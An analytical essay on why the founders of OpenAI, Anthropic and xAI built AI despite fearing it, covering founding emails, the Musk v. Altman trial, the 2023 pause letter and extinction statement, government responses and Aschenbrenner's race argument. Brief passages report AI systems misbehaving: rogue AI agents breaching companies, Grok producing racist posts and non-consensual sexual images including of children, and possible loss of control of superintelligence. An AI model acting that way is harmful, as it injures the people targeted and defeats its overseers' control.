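The leading founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI thought AI could be catastrophic before they set out to build it. OpenAI began in 2015 as Sam Altman's idea for "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed it to Elon Musk, who had been warning the public about AI since the summer of 2014. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

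### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepMind's founders had also worried about the dangers of AI. One of them, Shane Legg, had said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and the founders asked Google for an ethics board as part of the sale.

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI far more capable than people could pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Bostrom wanted developers to collaborate, because competition would tempt them to neglect safety. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued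 existence, and in a second post asked governments to regulate it. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts.

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Google cofounder Larry Page. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes his claim that Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as the AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said he went on to ask what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated the meeting to 2015. His biographer Walter Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, which would make it an unlikely immediate trigger.

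Altman put the argument for OpenAI most simply in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff be paid like those at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

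Altman's conclusion holds only if the new laboratory is safer than Google and doesn't make Google hurry too much, and he doesn't argue for either premise in the email. Any developer who joins a race out of fear relies on similar premises.

Altman also still favored some restraint. In his first email he promised to "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he proposed delaying a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, partly because he thought more people would support it then. Musk agreed to the whole plan. Altman may have been right about the letter, but he put building first while he still thought regulation was worth asking for, so his belief that AI was inevitable can't fully explain that choice.

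### Money, secrecy and control

The founders soon learned that competing with Google was expensive. In November 2015 Musk warned that a $100 million budget would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

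By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another email that month, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he guessed that the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years was probably above 10%. He called for a "high sense of urgency" and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Belfield draws the opposite lesson from the German bomb programme and the missile gap. Overestimating a rival does little harm if it only wastes effort, but it does more if the effort itself makes the danger worse.

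The founders also discussed secrecy within a month of the launch. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails told Musk that giving powerful AI away could increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that publishing research would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". When he testified ten years later about wanting an open-source nonprofit, he did not mention that the company was supposed to become less open.

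In 2017 Sutskever estimated that OpenAI needed to increase its supply of specialised AI training chips from 600 to 5,000, and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. A nonprofit was unlikely to raise that much, so Musk and the others agreed to create a for-profit company. By then Musk also saw China as a rival. He forwarded an article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman agreed and outlined a path in which OpenAI would go from a nonprofit to a for-profit and then, at an unspecified date, become a government project.

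The negotiations broke down over control. Musk wanted more than half the shares and said he would "unequivocally have initial control". Sutskever and Brockman answered that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", which they had feared under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and now feared under Musk as well. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that when the cofounders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

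Sutskever and Brockman were motivated by self-interest as well as fear that month. They offered to give up equity to keep Musk, but admitted that the hope of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its nonprofit, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In July 2019 OpenAI said that building a product would be the most obvious way to pay for computing but "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It licensed its technology to Microsoft instead, then released ChatGPT three years later.

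### Sworn testimony and a verdict about time

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports evidence that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Page and by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time.

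Musk also testified that AI could end up "killing us all" if people who hoped to profit from it were in charge, and he later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said outside the testimony that it was "ironic" for Musk to be creating a company in the same field despite the risks, TechRadar reports.

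The jury decided that Musk had sued too late. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* notes that the unanimous verdict rested on the statute of limitations and did not settle how far a nonprofit may restructure after making promises to its donors. The jurors therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and nobody had asked them whether either man's fear of AI was sincere. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gonzalez Rogers had said early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers. Musk said he would appeal.

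The emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than sworn testimony given eleven years later, because the founders wrote them at the time, although the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to publish. An oath makes it riskier to lie about a meeting or a payment, but it does much less to ensure that people describe their past motives accurately, especially with billions of dollars at stake.

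### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that addressed the danger of a race. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. One would expect such a promise from people who cared more about a safe outcome than about winning.

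The same charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, because advocating policy and safety would not be enough. Jack Clark, who then worked for OpenAI and later cofounded Anthropic, presented the charter to the US Congress that month. His written testimony (Clark, 2018) recommended policies that would let the United States both lead AI development and coordinate the world's response to it. An organisation can aim to lead and still step aside for another only if it is willing to recognise that the other has overtaken it.

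The wording left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI. In a tight race, each company can believe that it will finish first, so the condition may never apply. The clause also did not cover a reckless rival in the lead, the case that had worried the founders in 2015.

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. OpenAI did discuss joining with Anthropic in November 2023, but those talks arose from a leadership crisis, when the board briefly dismissed Altman. OpenAI has not publicly declared that any competitor met the charter's condition.

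OpenAI's 2018 charter treated competition near AGI as a reason to stop, and promised to step aside. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. OpenAI left the charter on its website, so it did not formally withdraw the promise. In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, but also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

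A collaboration that included every leading company might reduce the danger more than one company's withdrawal, after which the others would keep racing. Still, the 2018 promise committed OpenAI to giving something up in a situation that outsiders could at least try to identify, and the 2026 principles include no such commitment.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that the risks had made him question whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the level of danger depended on how developers trained, tested and restrained their systems. He argues that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

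Anthropic's founders also hoped to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top". The company has argued that researchers need access to the most powerful models to learn how such models go wrong.

Some evidence supports the theory. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. However, governments were pressing companies for such policies in the same months, so Anthropic's example may have had little influence.

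A company can't lead by example commercially unless its products are nearly as good as its competitors', so it has to keep up, which gives the others a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, careful work may not be enough, and the case for a careful developer at the frontier weakens.

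Anthropic's promises to pause have come to depend more on what its rivals do. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if the required safeguards were not ready. A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to develop an equally dangerous model without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It would now delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead.

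Anthropic had moved from holding back whatever others did to holding back only under favourable conditions. That may be sensible if pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful company. But every company can reason the same way, and when each refuses to stop alone, it confirms the others' belief that nobody will stop.

Anthropic did hold back in November 2026, postponing the first stage of training its next model until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company needed time to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no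 security incident had prompted the training delay.

The delay is evidence that concern about safety can change what Anthropic does, even when the company loses something by it. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had been behind, because a company in front loses less by waiting. Two months before the delay, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

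### Musk starts again

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause. At the launch in July, he said AI was coming whether or not he took part. He also claimed his approach was safer. He said an AI built to be curious and to seek the truth would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Unlike Altman's email, this gave a reason to think the newcomer would be safer.

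xAI's conduct has given little support to that claim. Axios points out that its chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and created sexual images of adults without their consent and of children. When Savitt asked Musk what he knew of OpenAI's safety procedures, he replied that a company seeking a profit couldn't be safe. He did not seem to recognise the term "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's risks and test results. Someone who entered a race mainly because his rivals were careless would have good reason to find out what precautions they took.

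None of this proves that Musk was insincere. He had warned about AI for years when he had no AI company to promote, and he may have feared it while also wanting to own it. But the facts fit Savitt's account at least as well. Musk demanded control of OpenAI in 2017, left when he didn't get it, and founded a competitor after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

### Did risk advocates speed AI up?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone, so if Altman was right, this would be a clear example of a warning that backfired.

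Altman was well placed to know about OpenAI, but he was also needling a prominent critic. In their founding emails, OpenAI's founders wrote at length about Google and DeepMind and did not mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's link to DeepMind is better documented. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. Through the conference they met Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, also invested in DeepMind and has given money to safety organisations.

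| Event | Part played by people worried about AI | What might have happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's early funding | Introduced its founders to an investor and supplied some of the money | The founders find other backers later, or join a large company |
| The founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Shaped Altman's and Musk's view of the danger | Most of the researchers work for Google or Facebook |
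| The release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Founded the company that released it | Google, which had similar chatbots, keeps them private for longer |
| The founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Founded it themselves | The founders stay at OpenAI, or work on safety elsewhere |

Commercial incentives would have driven AI forward in each of these cases. Google and Facebook were hiring AI researchers before OpenAI existed, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, emailed Musk that Google had 83 submissions to a leading AI conference, while the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each.

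Without OpenAI, its researchers would mostly have gone on building AI elsewhere. In notes on pay from February 2016, Brockman recorded that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding team about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI paid its founding researchers salaries of $275,000. Their willingness to take less suggests that the mission, or at least the freedom, mattered to them. But OpenAI took most of its talent from other laboratories, so it added less to the total talent working on AI than its size suggests.

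A new company can also accelerate a field by bidding up salaries, showing investors what is possible, and pushing its rivals to release products early, as ChatGPT did to Google. Karpathy wrote in the same correspondence with Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. The founders most plausibly brought forward today's chatbots and the investment that followed by months or perhaps a few years. This estimate can't be tested, and it leaves largely open whether AI would have reached its present abilities by now anyway.

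Safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic counts as evidence of caution. Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, and in 2017 staff of OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour. Anthropic has produced much of the research on what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, place assessors inside it in November 2026. But safety research can also help companies compete. The 2017 method made AI systems more obedient and also helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, a product that people wanted to use.

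Warnings about superintelligence may also have sped up AI by advertising it. People who give these warnings have to explain that superintelligence is possible and would be immensely powerful, and some of their audience may remember mainly the power. An investor excited by that description could fund AI without fearing a rival or believing that AI is inevitable. If this was the main way warnings led to building, offering the audience a better remedy would not have prevented the speedup.

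The warnings also did not recommend what the founders did. Bostrom had urged collaboration, and he coauthored the 2013 model in which adding teams to a race usually raises the chance of disaster. Altman and Musk accepted such arguments about the threat but did not follow the advice. Yudkowsky's institute, which had the same fears but less money, never tried to build the most powerful models.

### Telling a motive from a justification

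Altman's email predates the company, but he wrote it to win Musk's support. A diary entry from early 2015, or a message to someone who thought fears of AI were silly, would be better evidence of his motives. So would a record of the options he rejected. The published emails discuss salaries and shares in detail, but they do not compare founding a laboratory with campaigning for regulation first or joining DeepMind to make it safer.

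Founders' concern about AI is harder to fake when acting on it requires them to give something up. Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, although he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator. Giving up money does not rule out a desire for power or a place in history. To rule those out, a founder would have to give up control, for example by handing a leading model to a competitor with a better safety record.

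Researchers could also test the founders' motives by looking at what OpenAI did after its original reason for racing had largely disappeared. The founders' stated reason in 2015 was Google's dominance, but ChatGPT later put OpenAI ahead of Google. A company that had raced only to prevent a monopoly could have slowed down then. OpenAI kept expanding, much as the Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos Mission found no German bomb. It had new competitors by then, including Anthropic, so the founders could still say that someone less careful was close behind. Since they could say this about any rival, it is weak evidence of their original motive.

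Comparing companies would best show what the fear changed. If concern about extinction drives decisions, companies founded on it should spend a larger share of their computing on safety than Meta or Amazon do, and should delay more releases for safety reasons when a rival is about to overtake them. A company's wording alone is a poor guide to its decisions. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI removed all mention of safety from the mission in its tax filings in 2024, two years before it invited outside assessors into its offices.

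## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. Two public warnings appeared over the next eleven weeks. The pause letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading laboratory is known to have done so. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, which made no comparably specific request.

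### What the two texts asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and observed by every key developer. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the letter did not call for ending all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market.

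The letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, whether we should automate all jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It never used the word "extinction". It also said restraint was possible, since society had already held back from human cloning and from altering the genes that children inherit. Because it paired a threat with a feasible response, it was a complete fear appeal by Kim Witte's standard.

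On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it aimed to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, but a developer that learns its rivals are also afraid still doesn't know whether they would stop.

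| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | Human extinction |
| Action | A six-month pause, shared safety rules, new regulators | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Who should act | All AI laboratories, or governments if they refused | Nobody named |
| Well-known signatories | Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates |

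The statement's other signatories included the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a US congressman, professors at Chinese universities and two cofounders of xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no Meta leaders had signed. Fortune (2023) observed that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the statement.

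*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of the early signatories it covered had much hope of a six-month pause, and that most did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. These signatories wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, says he never expected an immediate pause and wanted people to "feel safe having the conversation".

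The signatories who replied may not be typical of the other 31,000 or so. But they are a clear example of people who doubted that a remedy would be adopted and signed anyway, because they thought signing could achieve something smaller.

### What the developers did

OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, though apparently without having to change its plans. In April, Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May, he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). Nobody outside the company was checking whether it was training a successor.

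On 10 May, seven weeks after the letter, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". The research group Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version took about 50 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 21 trillion trillion for GPT-4. Both figures are rough, and more computing does not guarantee a more powerful model, but this was the kind of training run the letter was meant to stop. Hassabis, whose laboratory was building Gemini, signed the extinction statement 20 days after the announcement.

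New competitors also arrived. Musk founded xAI in the month he signed the letter, and former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April. By February 2024, Mistral and the slightly older Inflection had each released a model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with about half as much computing as GPT-4. Inflection's head, Mustafa Suleyman, had signed the extinction statement. Since the proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, companies that were still catching up could have complied without slowing down. A pause would have reduced the leaders' advantage, so they had a commercial reason to refuse, and also a safety reason if they distrusted the newcomers.

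Asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the standard reason for carrying on: "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Pichai saw no effective way to pause without governments. He also accepted that it was possible for AI to destroy humanity. His answer fits the hypothesis that people who see a threat but doubt that restraint can work will keep building.

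But the letter had addressed this problem by proposing a government moratorium that would bind every company in the country. Pichai supported regulation without supporting a moratorium, so distrust of other companies can't be his whole reason.

A national moratorium would not have bound China. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Tegmark thought lobbyists exaggerated this problem to defeat regulation. He noted that China had restricted its technology companies more than America had, and argued that the Communist Party had its own reasons to fear a company with a superintelligence.

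Later evidence, which Schmidt couldn't have had in April 2023, suggests that he overestimated how much six months would matter. The earliest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, which covers only publicly known models, is GLM-4. It appeared in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4, and used a little over half as much computing. A six-month pause would have narrowed the American lead but probably not ended it.

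Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute complained in its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that companies admitted the risks but would not say when or how they might slow down. After a year, the institute's executive director, Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

That doesn't mean the letter backfired, because Microsoft and Google were already hurrying before it appeared. In February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that "a race starts today", and Google was already speeding up its reviews of new products. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious and believed they had slowed down a little, but he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have moved without it.

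### What governments did

Governments did much more than the companies. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament. She then urged the European Union to adopt its AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. In the same speech she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, so she wanted Europe to be both careful and competitive.

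On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to cooperate on safe AI. Britain and the United States also set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The European Parliament passed the AI Act the following March.

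The warnings did not cause all of this. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have drawn politicians' attention to AI without any open letters. But von der Leyen's speech is direct evidence that the extinction statement reached the Commission's president, who used it to argue for regulation. Britain announced its summit in early June, about a week after the statement appeared. Officials must have begun planning earlier, so the statement probably did more to help the summit's reception than to prompt the decision to hold it. Tegmark credited the pause letter with making politicians comfortable asking about the danger.

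Europe and Britain responded with testing, reporting and regulation rather than fatalism or a crash programme to build superintelligence first. Officials could take these steps on their own authority, and none required a leading company to stop.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations. That was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, too high to cover the models that had prompted the alarm. The only models on Epoch's list with estimates above the threshold, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, came out after the revocation. The order also covered companies' training plans, so it may have had some effect before it was revoked.

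The American institute still exists in a weaker form as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

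The US government has returned to testing AI models, but only voluntarily. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a framework in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released the text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes results simply because it trusts institutions. The government could demand test results under Biden's order, but a voluntary framework depends on companies agreeing to take part. If the framework is secret, outsiders also can't judge how demanding the tests are.

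Britain kept its institute and enlarged it. The AI Security Institute, which took its present name in February 2025, is part of the government's science and technology department and tests the most powerful models before release. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. The 2023 warnings helped create the institute, but they don't explain the new money, which followed security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Britain also still wants growth, and *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) presents the same package as a way to expand British AI companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

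The AI Act is the most durable of the measures. It became law in August 2024, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking it. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Bletchley promises were never binding, so countries could ignore them without revoking them.

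### Were the warnings good for business?

Since 2023, critics have accused AI companies of talking about extinction for their own benefit. One accusation is that such talk advertises their products by making them sound powerful enough to end civilisation. Another is that it is a regulatory strategy to shift lawmakers' attention from harms the companies are already causing to distant dangers that only those companies seem qualified to manage.

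In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic, flooding the debate with future risks. Before 2023, official documents on AI from Washington and Brussels discussed proven problems such as discrimination and never mentioned societal collapse. Then von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, shortly afterwards, praised voluntary rules that American companies had accepted.

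This sequence shows that the statement changed what politicians talked about, but it is weaker evidence that the statement helped the companies. Kayser-Bril leaves out that von der Leyen urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly, after quoting the statement and before praising the voluntary rules. He also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but a nonprofit wrote and published it. This matters for the charge because independent researchers were already giving the warning, so the companies did not have to invent it.

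In September 2026, several company heads called for AI development to slow down. That month, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article in *The Intercept*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, so it could be correct even if the roughly half of Americans in the POLITICO poll who believed AI leaders were sincere are right.

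The charge that the warnings were convenient needs evidence about their effects. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested what readers worry about and did not measure how lawmakers spend their time. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, and they cite critics who think such fears have steered American policy towards speculative threats. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety testing of the most advanced models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

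SB 1047 may have distracted legislators from other problems, but it is a poor example of a strategy that served the companies. The organisation behind one of the warnings soon used that warning against a company that had endorsed it. OpenAI, whose head had signed the extinction statement, publicly opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although he owned an AI company by then. In March 2024, Aguirre complained that large technology companies were "aggressively lobbying against regulation" while admitting the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

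Many of the signatories had no product to sell either. They included climate scientists, a constitutional lawyer, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. Some academics have consulting contracts or shares in technology companies, but company profits can't plausibly explain why most of them signed. If the warnings were advertising, Meta's leaders also had reason to sign, since the company was spending heavily on AI, yet none of them did. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the September 2026 warnings, which is further evidence that such warnings don't work as advertising.

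The charge is much better at explaining which warning the company heads chose. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that required nothing of them, but not a letter that would have limited their next models. They might have done this to look responsible without giving anything up. But Pichai's reasoning could also explain the choice, since an executive who feared extinction and expected rivals to ignore a pause could sincerely sign the statement and reject the letter. An executive's response to a proposed government rule that bound every competitor would help distinguish the two explanations. SB 1047 came close to such a test, and OpenAI's opposition to the bill counts against the company, although it argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

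The comparison with tobacco also suggests looking for better evidence in internal documents. Lawsuits eventually forced cigarette companies to release theirs, which showed that executives had privately accepted dangers they publicly disputed. The OpenAI emails released in Musk's lawsuit show no similar gap between private and public views. Altman and Musk were discussing the dangers of AI in private in 2015, when they had no product to advertise and no regulator to distract. They therefore probably did not invent the fear in 2023, though they may later have found it useful.

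## From superintelligence forecasts to a race with China, 2024 to 2026

Eric Schmidt objected to the 2023 pause letter, arguing that a pause would benefit China. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, made a similar, book-length case in *Situational Awareness*. He considers controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and thinks failure could easily be catastrophic. Yet he concludes that the United States must build superintelligence well before China does.

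### How the danger becomes a reason to race

Aschenbrenner sets out most of the argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has seven steps:

1. Someone will build superintelligence before 2030.
2. It will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps enough to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.
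3. China can catch up by building power stations faster than America and stealing its algorithms or finished models.
4. A dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.
5. People may lose control of superintelligence, or use it to make new weapons of mass destruction. The danger is greatest in a close race, when neither side dares to slow down.
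6. A treaty would not hold, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a permanent advantage within months.
7. America should therefore build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once China knows it will lose.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would matter far more than a better missile, and is too powerful for America to let China build it first. He also thinks it could escape its makers' control, which would normally be a reason to hold back. But he thinks the harder it is to control, the larger the lead America needs, because he wants developers to be able to stop for, say, six months at a critical moment. A country could do that with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

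This fits the hypothesis that people who feel threatened take whatever action they believe is open to them. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and believes that an American lead would work. He also treats the technology as inevitable. His closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, opens with the physicist James Chadwick recalling that he realised in 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable", and that he then took sleeping pills every night for 28 years.

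Aschenbrenner is less afraid of losing control than many people who want to stop. He had put the chance of doom at about 5% the year before, and he dismisses "rabid claims of 99% odds". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence built with current methods, an extra six months would probably not save anyone. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* starts from much the same military premises but reaches the opposite conclusion.

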